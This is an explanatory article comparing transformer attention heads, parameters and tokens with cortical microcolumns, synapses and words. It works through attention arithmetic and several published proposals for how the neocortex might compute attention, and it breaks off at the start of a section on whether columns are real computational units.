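# Can scaling transformers alone reach human-level cognition? Attention heads, cortical microcolumns, tokens and words

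## What is being compared when a transformer is measured against a brain?

A transformer is a type of artificial neural network, a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training on examples. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger, which has led people to compare them with the brain, also a network of very many simple parts. If the two were the same sort of thing at different sizes, the difference in size would indicate how far AI still has to go. Many forecasts of human-level AI are based on roughly this reasoning.

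Comparing a transformer with a brain requires a common unit, and people have proposed several. They have compared parameters with synapses (the connections between brain cells), attention heads (components of a transformer) with cortical microcolumns (thin columns of cells in the brain's outer layer), and the pieces of text a model processes with the words a child hears. Judging any of these pairings requires some knowledge of how transformers and brains work.

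### One sentence through a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, a group based mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They built it for machine translation, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation piece by piece. Most current language models keep only a version of the decoder and use it to continue a text. They are far larger and differ in many details, but they keep the main steps, and the 2017 base model is small enough to follow step by step.

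A tokenizer first cuts a text such as "They tied the boat up at the river bank" into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The English–German model of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and for each one it stored an embedding vector, a list of 512 numbers. These numbers are parameters too, set by training. The model looks up the vector of every token in the text and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the next step, attention, would otherwise have no information about word order. Apart from the position information, "bank" has the same vector at this stage as it would in a text about loans.

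Attention is the step at which information passes between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters and so produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the first token draws on the second. The value is what it draws. For all tokens at once, the formula is

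Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole text, one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, which one gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The number dₖ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model. Long vectors tend to give large dot products: if the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the training procedure with almost no signal to work from, and they divided by √dₖ to keep the scores in range. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

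This example shows the arithmetic for a text of three tokens, "the river bank". Each key has four entries, so √dₖ = 2, and the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1). All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Key | Query of "bank" · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
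| bank | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The exponentials are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72. They add up to about 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's output for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (2, 2), or roughly (3.2, 0.5). If the first entry stood for water and the second for money, the value for "bank" alone, (2, 2), would be split evenly between the two, but the head's output would be mostly about water. The entries in a trained model have no such labels, and finding out what a given head does takes separate research.

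In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. This is necessary because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text simultaneously, and its input would otherwise contain the answers.

The original model has eight heads in each attention step, each with its own matrices, so that one head can pick up a grammatical relation while another links a noun to its context. The model joins their eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix, which brings it back to 512 numbers per token. After attention comes the feedforward network. It handles each token's vector separately, expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero and compresses the result to 512 again:

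FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feedforward network passes no information between tokens, but it holds most of the parameters. In one encoder layer of the original transformer, its two matrices contain about 2.1 million numbers, while the matrices of all eight attention heads together contain about 1.05 million, so counting heads covers only the smaller part of the layer.

After each step, the model adds the step's output to its input (this is the residual connection) and rescales the sum, so the vector for "bank" accumulates contributions rather than being overwritten. An attention step and a feedforward network make up a layer, and each layer in a stack takes the output of the one below. The encoder and decoder of the 2017 transformer had six layers each. All layers in a stack have the same structure, but each has its own parameters.

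At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After "river bank", a full stop might get 0.3, "and" 0.2, and "trombone" almost 0. This completes one forward pass. To write more than one token, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. Training uses the same pass, then compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The larger of the two models in the 2017 paper went through 300,000 such adjustments in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

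Transformers can process a whole training text in parallel, which bears directly on scale. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent, reading a text position by position, so each computation had to wait for the one before. As Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, an attention layer relates all positions to one another in a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text. However, the work in the attention step grows with the square of the text's length.

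### The neocortex

When people compare a transformer with "the brain", they usually mean the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which handles much of perception, planning, voluntary movement and language. In humans it has a surface area of 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres and an average thickness of 2.6 millimetres, according to the review *Length of the Neurogenic Period*. It makes up about 80 per cent of the brain's mass but contains a much smaller share of its neurons. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, of which the neocortex is by far the largest part. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the head.

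These totals are less certain than they look. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the figure of 86 billion to a study of four male brains and calculates that this sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. For a second study, of five female brains, it calculates a range of 61 to 73 billion, and it finds no clear explanation for the difference between the two studies. Counts for the cortex alone also vary. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives 12 to 16 billion, while *Length of the Neurogenic Period* reports figures as high as 21 to 26 billion from other counting methods.

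A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses down a single long fibre, the axon. An axon connects to another cell at a synapse, whose strength can change with use, which is why people liken synapses to parameters. The most detailed picture of how densely the cortex packs these connections comes from *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024). The team cut a piece of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, into more than 5,000 slices and imaged each with an electron microscope. About one cubic millimetre of tissue held some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Two thirds of the synapses were excitatory, meaning that they make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and the rest were inhibitory. Each neuron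 received thousands of weak connections and occasionally a very strong one, in which a single axon formed up to 50 synapses on the same cell. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but the team could not rule out subtle effects of the epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it.

Under the microscope, the neocortex shows six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. They are strata of a sheet less than three millimetres thick, and signals run up and down between them within a small patch. The shared word can mislead, because a transformer layer is one stage in a long chain of processing. *An FPGA-Based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator*, which describes a hardware model of the cortex, gives the average distribution of neurons as 5 per cent in layer 1, 35 per cent in layers 2 and 3 together, 20 per cent in layer 4, and 40 per cent in layers 5 and 6 together.

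Between 70 and 80 per cent of neocortical neurons are pyramidal cells. A pyramidal cell has one long dendrite that rises towards the surface and shorter ones around its base, so it can collect different inputs at different heights. According to Mahon, a pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the human temporal cortex has around 20,000 synapses, while the average over all neurons in part of the temporal lobe is about 4,850. Most of the remaining neurons are inhibitory cells, which regulate the activity of their neighbours. Signals follow much the same main local route in most regions and species. Input reaches layer 4 or the cells just above it, upper-layer pyramidal cells send a strong signal down to layer 5, and the deep layers send output to the rest of the brain and the spinal cord. The upper layers also exchange signals with other parts of the cortex.

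Much of the cortex's input from outside comes through the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain that relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin. Every cortical area also sends fibres back to the thalamus. But the thalamus supplies only a small share of a cortical neuron's input. Even in layer 4, where thalamic fibres mainly arrive, fewer than 10 per cent of incoming connections come from the thalamus and the rest come from elsewhere in the cortex, according to the *Cortex Simulator* paper.

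Anatomists also divide the sheet vertically. In the 1930s Rafael Lorente de Nó saw that neurons in rodents connect much more up and down than sideways, and suggested that the cortex consists of upright elementary units. About twenty years later Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. All the cells along one vertical track responded to light touch on the skin, while all those along another responded to deeper stimulation. Researchers went on to define units of two sizes based on this work.

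The smaller unit is the microcolumn, or minicolumn, a strand of roughly 80 to 120 neurons that runs through the layers of the cortex. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005), in *The Human Connectome*, give its diameter as 30 to 50 micrometres, about half the width of a human hair. In the primary visual cortex of primates, a microcolumn typically holds more than twice as many neurons as elsewhere. The usual figure of 200 million microcolumns in a human comes from dividing 20 billion neurons by 100 neurons per microcolumn. Starting from 16 billion neurons gives 160 million. Sporns and colleagues expected a brain map at about this scale to have between 10 million and 100 million elements.

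A macrocolumn is a group of perhaps 50 to 100 neighbouring microcolumns that share an input, in a patch about half a millimetre wide. A human would then have two to four million macrocolumns, though another estimate is only 150,000. "Cortical column" on its own usually means a macrocolumn.

Many macrocolumns make up a cortical area, a region with its own function and connections, such as the primary visual cortex. Small-brained mammals have about 10 to 15 areas. The most widely used map of the human cortex, by Matthew Glasser and colleagues, has 180 in each hemisphere. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* notes that 97 of these were new, which suggests how much the count depends on the criteria for drawing boundaries. Some researchers have tried to match these structures with the parts of a transformer. For example, Granier and Senn (2025) propose in *Multihead self-attention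 in cortico-thalamic circuits* that a whole area could do the work of one attention head.

### What "scaling alone" and "human-level cognition" can mean

In the narrow sense, scaling alone means using more parameters, data and computation for next-token training without changing the architecture. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to these quantities, originally described this kind of scaling. The wide sense adds more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, such as a mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. It also adds more computation when the model is used, mostly by letting it write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Neither sense includes a different architecture or a new procedure by which a model would keep changing its own parameters as it works.

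Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference between the narrow and wide senses of "scaling". A developer might double a model's training text and get only a slight improvement, then add reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought and get a large one. An observer using the narrow sense would report that scaling has run out and that something new had to replace it, while one using the wide sense would report that scaling still works. They may agree on every measurement and on what the next model will be able to do. Similarly, one person can believe without contradiction that "predicting text will never be enough" and that "transformers will get there".

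The term "human-level cognition" is at least as loose. It can mean that a system matches people on particular tasks. In this sense, networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs reached human level at one task in the 2010s, when they passed human accuracy on a standard test of object recognition. This definition still requires specifying which people set the standard, since an average adult and the best specialist can differ greatly in performance.

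A more demanding reading requires a single system to do nearly everything a person can do with their mind, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are of this type. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, from the software company Galois, defines AGI by general cognitive abilities that are not tied to a problem or task. It adds the stricter requirement that AGI should be essentially indistinguishable from human intelligence.

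The third reading compares how people and models learn. People acquire a language from the speech around them, pick up a new job in weeks and retain what they have learned. A model could match a lawyer at every legal task, but if it had trained on more text than any lawyer could read in many lifetimes, one could still deny that it learns law as a person does. This difference may not matter to an employer who cares only about the finished work, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a model could cope in a field with little written material.

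### The argument in steps

Most comparisons of size rest on a few premises. Optimists and sceptics about scale tend to accept the first three.

1. A transformer and a neocortex each consist of a few kinds of unit, repeated many times.
2. What such a system can do depends mainly on how many units it has and on how much each unit can do.
3. The human neocortex has far more units than today's transformers, or richer ones.
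4. The optimist adds that more parameters, data and computation can make up for whatever the cortex has more of, and concludes that scaling alone will close the gap. The sceptic adds that some of what the cortex has does not come from enlarging a transformer, and concludes that scaling alone will not close it.

For transformers, the first premise is true by construction. For the cortex, it goes back to Mountcastle, who wrote in *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997) that the classical areas consist of local circuits "repeated iteratively within each area". He acknowledged that these modules differ between large regions in their cell types, connections and mode of processing. The choice of unit is also unsettled. Galois quotes the philosopher John Searle's worry that treating the neuron as the basic functional unit of the brain may be like treating the molecule as the basic functional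 unit of a car.

The argument depends on the second premise, which usually goes unstated. Its biological support comes from comparing species. Mahon found that cell types, electrical properties and circuits are strikingly alike across marsupial and placental mammals, and that humans have about as many cortical neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports a common view that larger brains gained computing power by replicating microcolumns. On that view, evolution relied heavily on scaling. Mahon also lists facts that fit less well. Gorillas and oxen have brains of similar weight, about 500 grams, but behave very differently, and crows manage sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 grams.

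The third premise says that the cortex has more units or that each unit is richer, and these two possibilities call for different comparisons. If the cortex merely has more units, the gap is a ratio, and researchers can estimate when hardware will close it. If each unit is richer, that ratio means little without an exchange rate, such as the number of parameters needed to do the work of one synapse.

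The two camps disagree at the fourth step, where the answer can depend on what the terms mean. One could consistently hold that scaling in the wide sense will bring transformers to expert level on most tasks, that scaling in the narrow sense would have fallen well short of this, and that neither will produce a system that learns from as little as a child does.

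## What would a microcolumn have to do to work like an attention head?

Comparing the number of microcolumns with the number of attention heads makes sense only if the two do comparable work. To do what a head does, a piece of cortex would have to multiply two signals (the query and the key), divide the product by a total over all the tokens, and use the result to scale a third signal (the value). Physiologists have found neurons that do something like each of these operations. How the cortex might combine them into a head is conjecture, and the published conjectures contradict one another. In one, a column handles a pair of tokens, while in another it carries a single token. Depending on the conjecture, a cortical area can be one head or a whole transformer layer.

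### One microcolumn for each pair of tokens

Granier and Senn give the microcolumn the most precise role. In their model, a pyramidal cell multiplies two sets of inputs, one at its base and one on its long upper dendrite, called the apical dendrite. A superficial pyramidal cell, in layer 2 or 3, receives one entry of the query at its base and one entry of the key on its apical dendrite. A deep pyramidal cell, in layer 5, receives one entry of the value at its base, and its apical dendrite collects signals from all the superficial cells of the microcolumn. The superficial cells together compute how relevant a token is, and the deep cells pass on its content in proportion to that relevance.

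A few lines of algebra show that this wiring does what a head needs. Let q, k and v be the query, key and value, and let ⊙ stand for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The superficial cells together produce k ⊙ q, a vector with the entries k₁q₁, k₂q₂ and so on. Each of them connects to every deep cell with strength 1, which corresponds to a matrix A full of ones. Multiplying by A adds up all the entries, so every deep cell receives the same number, k₁q₁ + k₂q₂ + …, which is the dot product k·q. Each deep cell then multiplies this number by its own entry of the value:

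(A(k ⊙ q)) ⊙ v = (k·q) v

In the earlier example, "the river bank", the query for "bank" was (1, 2, 0, 1), and "river" had the key (1, 1, 0, 1) and the value (4, 0). Four superficial cells would multiply the matching entries of the query and key to produce (1, 2, 0, 1), which adds up to a score of 4. Two deep cells would then multiply the value by that score to produce (16, 0). A second microcolumn would do the same for "bank" itself, which has a score of 2 and a value of (2, 2), and would output (4, 4).

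These outputs still need scaling so that the weights sum to 1. The original transformer does this with softmax, but Granier and Senn consider softmax hard to build from neurons. In their circuit, the complete score k·q first exists in the apical dendrites of the deep cells, and softmax would require a total over those dendrites in many microcolumns. They use linear attention instead, a variant that machine-learning researchers had developed to save computation. It applies a function φ with positive outputs to every entry of the keys and queries, and the weight of token j for token i is

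φ(kⱼ)·φ(qᵢ) / Σ φ(kₘ)·φ(qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all tokens m. The denominator is now just the summed output of the superficial cells, and inhibitory neurons could collect that output and divide by it.

No entry in the example is negative, so φ can leave the numbers as they are. The scores of 0, 4 and 2 become weights of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, and the head's output is about (3.3, 0.7), close to the (3.2, 0.5) that softmax gave. The two rules differ more when scores are large. Doubling the query would raise the softmax weight of "river" from 0.67 to 0.87 but leave the linear weights unchanged, so a head with this φ cannot shift more weight to one token by making its query stronger.

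For a text of n tokens, one head in this scheme consists of n macrocolumns with n microcolumns each. Macrocolumn i handles token i. All its microcolumns receive that token's query, and the j-th one also receives the key and value of token j. Another group of deep cells adds up the results and sends the sum out of the macrocolumn. Each microcolumn therefore corresponds to one entry in the head's table of scores, so a head needs n² microcolumns.

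Granier and Senn equate the whole head with a cortical area. In their model, several areas receive the same tokens from one nucleus, or cluster of cells, in the thalamus. The areas process the tokens in parallel and send their results to a second nucleus, which adds them up. The model fits two known types of fibre from the thalamus to the cortex. "Core" fibres are dense and focused and end mainly in layer 4 and the lower part of layer 3, where the model needs queries. "Matrix" fibres spread widely and end mainly in layers 1 and 5, where it needs keys and values.

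If a head has n macrocolumns of n microcolumns each, a real cortical area should have as many macrocolumns as there are microcolumns in each one. Granier and Senn check this in the rodent barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. It has 33 macrocolumns, each about 200 micrometres wide, with room for about 33 microcolumns 30 micrometres wide. A microcolumn has about 100 neurons. They count a third of these as superficial pyramidal cells and a third as deep pyramidal cells, so queries, keys and values could have about 33 entries. The head would contain roughly 100,000 neurons. At that size, a mouse cortex of about 10 million neurons could hold around 100 heads.

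The striking match comes from one area, and average figures for humans do not reproduce it. If two to four million macrocolumns are spread over 360 areas, each area has 5,600 to 11,000 macrocolumns, but each macrocolumn has only 50 to 100 microcolumns. The much lower estimate of 150,000 macrocolumns reverses the mismatch, with about 400 macrocolumns per area and more than 1,300 microcolumns in each. These averages hide large differences between areas, but they give no reason to expect the two counts to be equal.

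### What n² microcolumns cost

The barrel cortex would have enough microcolumns for one head over 33 tokens, about the length of a long sentence. At 1,000 tokens, a head would need a million microcolumns, so 200 heads would use all 200 million in a human cortex. At about 14,000 tokens, a single head would use all of them. At 100,000 tokens, which current language models can handle, one head would need ten billion, or 50 times the human total. A head in a decoder, where no token attends to later ones, would need about half as many, which is still 25 times the human total.

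A computer also calculates a score for every pair of tokens, but it can run the calculations one after another on the same chip, and it stores each parameter matrix once. In the cortical circuit, every pair has its own cells with their own synapses. A transformer applies the same query matrix to every token, so n² microcolumns would need n² nearly identical sets of synapses to imitate it. Granier and Senn call this duplication a strong limitation. They suggest that innate wiring and learning together might produce similar connections across an area, and that the circuit would have to tolerate small differences between the copies.

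Linear attention offers another way out, because it allows the multiplications to happen in a different order. Leaving out the denominator, the output for token i is

Σ (φ(kⱼ)·φ(qᵢ)) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(qᵢ)

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so a circuit could compute the bracket once, store it and reuse it for every token. The work would then grow with n instead of n². With vectors of 33 entries, the stored result is a table of 33 × 33 numbers, however long the text is. Granier and Senn mention this possibility but do not work out a circuit for it. Such a circuit would no longer assign one microcolumn to each pair of tokens, and that assignment was the reason to expect a head to have as many microcolumns per macrocolumn as it has macrocolumns.

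Learning raises a related problem. Granier and Senn calculated how each matrix in a single attention block should change to reduce the error in its output, and they checked the formulas numerically. With shared matrices, each change is a sum over all pairs of tokens, so a synapse would need information from the entire area. They therefore give each microcolumn its own matrices and drop the division by the total. The rule for the key matrix of microcolumn j in macrocolumn i then becomes

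change in W ∝ (vⱼ·bᵢ) q̃ᵢ xⱼᵀ

Here xⱼ is the activity arriving at the synapse, and q̃ᵢ is the query after φ, scaled by how sensitively φ responds to the key. The factor vⱼ·bᵢ is the same throughout the microcolumn. This rule has the form of known rules in which a synapse changes according to the activity on its two sides. But bᵢ is an error signal that must travel back from the output to the microcolumn. Granier and Senn leave open which neurons would carry it, and whether a network with separate matrices would perform as well as an ordinary transformer.

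The model covers only attention. The feedforward network, which holds most of a layer's parameters, has no firm counterpart, and neither does the residual connection. It is also unclear how the cortex would keep earlier words available. A transformer has access to all the tokens of a text at once, but speech arrives one sound at a time, so something would have to store the keys and values of earlier words.

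*Implementation of a Cortico-Thalamic Transformer for understanding Language Processing* (Granier, Babu Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a first computer model based on the scheme. The model has four layers of six heads and 11.71 million parameters. The team trained it on a small standard dataset to translate English into German, and it scored 25.29 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This is below the state of the art, but it shows that the architecture can learn a language task. The team built the model to compare its queries, keys and values with recordings from human brains, but had not yet made that comparison.

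### A column that carries a token

Most comparisons between brains and artificial networks treat a whole cortical area as one network layer. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) start instead from a single column, because they think such comparisons wrongly ignore its six layers. Their March 2026 preprint equated a column with a token. In the journal version, published in October, a token is the momentary pattern of activity in a hypercolumn, a larger column made of many microcolumns that together serve one position on a sensory map. In this version, the circuit running through the hypercolumn's layers updates that pattern, doing the work of a complete transformer layer, including both attention and the feedforward network.

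In this scheme, the value comes from the thalamus through layer 4 and travels up to layers 2 and 3. Keys arrive sideways from neighbouring hypercolumns. Queries come down from higher areas and end in layer 1, on the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells. A dendrite responds strongly when it receives a matching query and key at the same time. Inhibitory cells make the matches compete, and the winners determine how much of the value gets through. Heads are groups of neurons within a column that share most of their input but have different connections to the surroundings.

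König and Negrello do not claim that the cortex carries out the transformer's equations. They list nine assumptions that one has to relax.

| In a standard transformer | In the cortex |
|---|---|
| A head computes exact queries, keys, values and softmax weights | Neurons perform similar operations in the same order, without the exact equations |
| A forward pass contains no loops | Columns contain strong loops, and their activity keeps changing |
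| Higher layers send nothing back during a pass | Higher areas influence lower ones throughout |
| Tokens are separate symbols or image patches | Tokens are patterns of activity that vary continuously across the cortical sheet |
| The input largely determines the internal state | The thalamus may supply only 10 to 15 per cent of a neuron's synapses, so context dominates |
| Each head has its own block of parameters | Heads are groups of neurons that share inputs and differ in their connections |
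| Each head has an explicit table of weights | Weighting emerges from changes in how strongly neurons respond |
| Each layer updates a token once | Loops refine the same pattern repeatedly |
| The feedforward network treats every token separately | Recoding within a column also depends on feedback from elsewhere |

Each of these changes brings the model closer to biology, but together they remove much of what distinguishes a transformer from other networks. In the model that remains, neurons match two signals, the matches compete, and the result controls a third signal. König and Negrello themselves point out that models of attention in the visual cortex already contained multiplication and competitive normalisation years before the transformer. Finding these operations in a column would therefore support the older models as well.

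The journal version is also more cautious than the preprint about how well the two structures line up. The original transformer diagram covers about one and a half of the proposed cortical modules, so the scheme has to add the missing half. The preprint described this as merely dividing up the same computation differently, while the published article calls it a modelling extension rather than an exact redrawing. In March, König and Negrello had also proposed that the sideways connections in early sensory areas act as a fixed attention matrix, which the brain learns from regularities such as how contours continue across an image. A fixed matrix would lack the main property of attention, since its weights would not depend on the current input. In the October version, the connections only make some matches more likely, and current activity still has to select among them.

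König and Negrello's preprint avoids a general error signal by using separate learning rules for values and for matching queries to keys. Synapses that carry values would change through ordinary correlation-based plasticity. Matching queries to keys would depend on layer 5 cells that fire a burst when input to the base and the apical dendrite coincides. Each burst would adjust the synapses at the base so that they predict the apical input better. This mechanism has good support in single cells, but the preprint does not show that many such cells, each following its local rule, would learn a task as a trained transformer does. Granier and Senn instead derive their rules from the error of the whole attention block, so they know what the rules would improve but not how neurons would deliver the error.

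The two schemes also treat softmax differently. König and Negrello argue in the journal version that normalisation must come before the weights are applied to the values. Granier and Senn replaced softmax with a rule that allows these steps to be reordered.

### Single cells and groups of columns

The mathematician David Mumford had looked for a similar mechanism inside individual neurons several years earlier. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020), he begins by simplifying the attention score. If x and y are the vectors of two tokens, the query is xW_Q, the key is yW_K, and their dot product equals x·M·yᵀ, with M = W_Q W_Kᵀ. A neuron would then only have to combine two signals through a learned table of strengths, M.

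Mumford suggests that a pyramidal cell could compare two tokens on the dendrites at its base, which can have up to 30,000 synapses in humans. Some of these synapses contain NMDA receptors, which respond when new input reaches a stretch of dendrite that earlier input has excited. If synapses for x and y alternate along the dendrite, these receptors could produce something like the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. The resulting excitation can last 100 milliseconds or more. Part of one cell might therefore be enough to compare two tokens, without a whole column.

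He expects to find the mechanism mainly in layers 2, 3 and 6, where compact cells receive feedback from higher areas. He doubts that long apical dendrites contribute much, because the signals they carry are too sparse to combine much information. Both column-based schemes, however, rely on these dendrites in layer 5.

Mumford also thinks feedback matters because, to recognise a face, the brain has to compare a stored memory with what the eyes currently see and notice the differences. He argues that general AI would need higher levels that hold memories and send them back to lower ones, and he proposes a new type of transformer whose queries and values come from the lower network and whose keys come from the higher one. This creates a loop, so the timing of signals becomes a problem, which it isn't in an ordinary forward pass. Part of his case is now out of date. He wrote in 2020 that transformers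 had made no impressive headway in computer vision, but they have since become a standard tool there without this kind of feedback.

In another proposal, *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (Garavaglia and Giunti, 2026), a head corresponds to a group of columns in the rear part of the temporal lobe, in the region traditionally called Wernicke's area. Each column processes one token. Inhibitory neurons carry the keys and act on the ends of other neurons' axons, where they can reduce the signal that gets across. The values rely on activity at one synapse prompting the dendrite to grow a small protrusion nearby, where a second axon can connect.

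This design's scoring stage needs one neuron, rather than one microcolumn, for each pair of tokens. That takes about 100 times fewer neurons, but the total still grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 100,000 tokens, a decoder head would need about five billion neurons for this stage, close to a third of the 16 billion in a human cerebral cortex. Garavaglia and Giunti do not yet have a circuit for softmax. They also leave open whether new connections could form fast enough for language, which would be a severe requirement for a listener who hears several words a second.

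They do make an unusually simple anatomical prediction. They place the heads of all layers in the temporal region and everything else in the frontal language region, so each layer sends its results forwards and every layer but the last sends something back. In a standard transformer with N layers, this gives N forward connections for every N − 1 backward ones. The arcuate fasciculus, the fibre bundle between the two regions, should therefore contain more axons running forwards than backwards. The predicted difference shrinks as N grows, from 20 per cent for six layers to about 1 per cent for a hundred, so a small or undetectable difference would hardly count against the idea.

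Granier and Senn compare a cortical area with an attention head, but even supporters of this comparison have not settled on it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026), which Senn co-wrote, compares an area with an entire transformer layer. It cites a later paper by Babu, Granier, Senn and others that keeps one head per area. The table shows how the same anatomical terms change meaning between proposals.

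| Proposal | Role of a column | Role of a larger region | Where a query meets a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granier and Senn | A microcolumn handles one pair of tokens | An area is one head | Superficial pyramidal cells |
| König and Negrello | A hypercolumn carries one token and updates it | Successive areas form a stack of layers | Dendrites of pyramidal cells in layers 2, 3 and 5 |
| Mumford | None in particular | Higher areas supply memories | Dendrites at the base of a single cell |
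| Garavaglia and Giunti | A column processes one token within one head | The rear temporal region holds the heads of all layers | Ends of axons, under the control of inhibitory cells |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | A local processing block | An area is one layer | Not specified |

Other researchers look beyond cortical columns. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues showed in 2023 how neurons could compute attention together with astrocytes, cells that surround many synapses and could supply the normalisation. Other models place the mechanism in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and where stored keys would retrieve stored values. Lyle Muller, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 2024 that waves of activity travelling across the cortex keep recent inputs available as context. This idea addresses the problem of past words, and Granier and Senn consider adding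 similar waves in the thalamus to their own model.

### Whether the cortex does what it could do

The algebra proves that a microcolumn could compute its part of linear attention if pyramidal cells multiply their inputs in the way Granier and Senn assume, but it does not show that any microcolumn does so. The evidence they cite concerns separate parts of the circuit. For example, input to the apical dendrite of a deep cell scales its response to other inputs, and silencing superficial cells with light changes how strongly deep cells respond. Granier and Senn built their model to fit these existing findings, so the findings do not count as successful predictions. Several incompatible schemes also fit the known anatomy about equally well. Granier and Senn write that they "do not claim that the brain implements transformers *per se*", and Garavaglia and Giunti call the existence of their circuit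 an open empirical question.

None of the four brain proposals in the table came with a new experiment on neurons, but König and Negrello say most clearly what would count against theirs. If they are right, neurons in the same column should respond alike to simple stimuli, such as a single bar of light, and differ much more when the scene or task is complex. A change of context should affect layers 2, 3 and 5 more than layer 4. Separate heads should show up as separate rhythms or separate kinds of dendritic activity, each linking a particular set of columns. They accept that finding none of these patterns would seriously challenge their proposal. A stricter test is whether a signal of the match comes first, followed by inhibition and then a change in what the column transmits.

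Granier and Senn's model instead implies that superficial cells in neighbouring microcolumns of one macrocolumn should share the same query but have different keys, so changing one item in the context should mainly affect one microcolumn. If disrupting astrocytes left attention-like normalisation intact, that would be evidence against the astrocyte model. To support Mumford's idea, experimenters would have to stimulate two sets of synapses on the same dendrite and find that the response follows the products of their activity, weighted by learned strengths.

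Recent work on the thalamus bears on these ideas only indirectly. *Higher-order thalamic bursts are drivers of attention control* (2026) used recordings from macaques during an attention task and found that rapid bursts of spikes in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with many links to the cortex, varied with attention and predicted the animals' behaviour. This supports the idea that the thalamus actively helps select information. However, "attention" here means an animal's focus on something it sees, whereas in a transformer it means a weighted sum, and the recordings do not show whether neurons compute such a sum.

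Westerhoff and colleagues tested a related idea by comparing the thalamus to a router, a small network that decides for each question which layers of a trained language model to skip or repeat. Across six models, searching through many layer sequences produced correct answers to far more questions than the normal forward pass did. But when they trained a router to choose the sequence in advance, with a prompt that already fixed the answer format, its first choice was the normal order on every model. They conclude that a working counterpart of the thalamus remains to be found.

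The cortical schemes will be hard to tell apart by experiment. In 2023, Samantha Debes and Valentin Dragoi reported that suppressing feedback to the visual cortex abolished the effect of attention there. Granier and Senn cite this result to support their view that feedback to layer 1 supplies keys, but it fits König and Negrello's scheme equally well, in which the same feedback supplies queries. The dot product is the same whichever input is called the query, so recording a cell that multiplies the two inputs cannot settle the matter. The schemes differ in where the content comes from. A transformer computes a token's key and value from the same vector, and in Granier and Senn's circuit matrix fibres bring both, the key to layer 1 and the value to layer 5. In König and Negrello's scheme, the content comes up through layer 4, while layer 1 receives goals and predictions from higher areas.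 An experiment could change what an animal sees while keeping its task the same, then check whether the signals in layer 1 follow the content or the task.

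## Are attention heads and microcolumns real units of computation?

Counting attention heads or microcolumns measures computing power only if each one does a separable piece of work. Researchers can check this by comparing what a part and its neighbours respond to, or by removing the part and seeing what the system can no longer do. Neither heads nor microcolumns pass these tests consistently.

### The column as a building block

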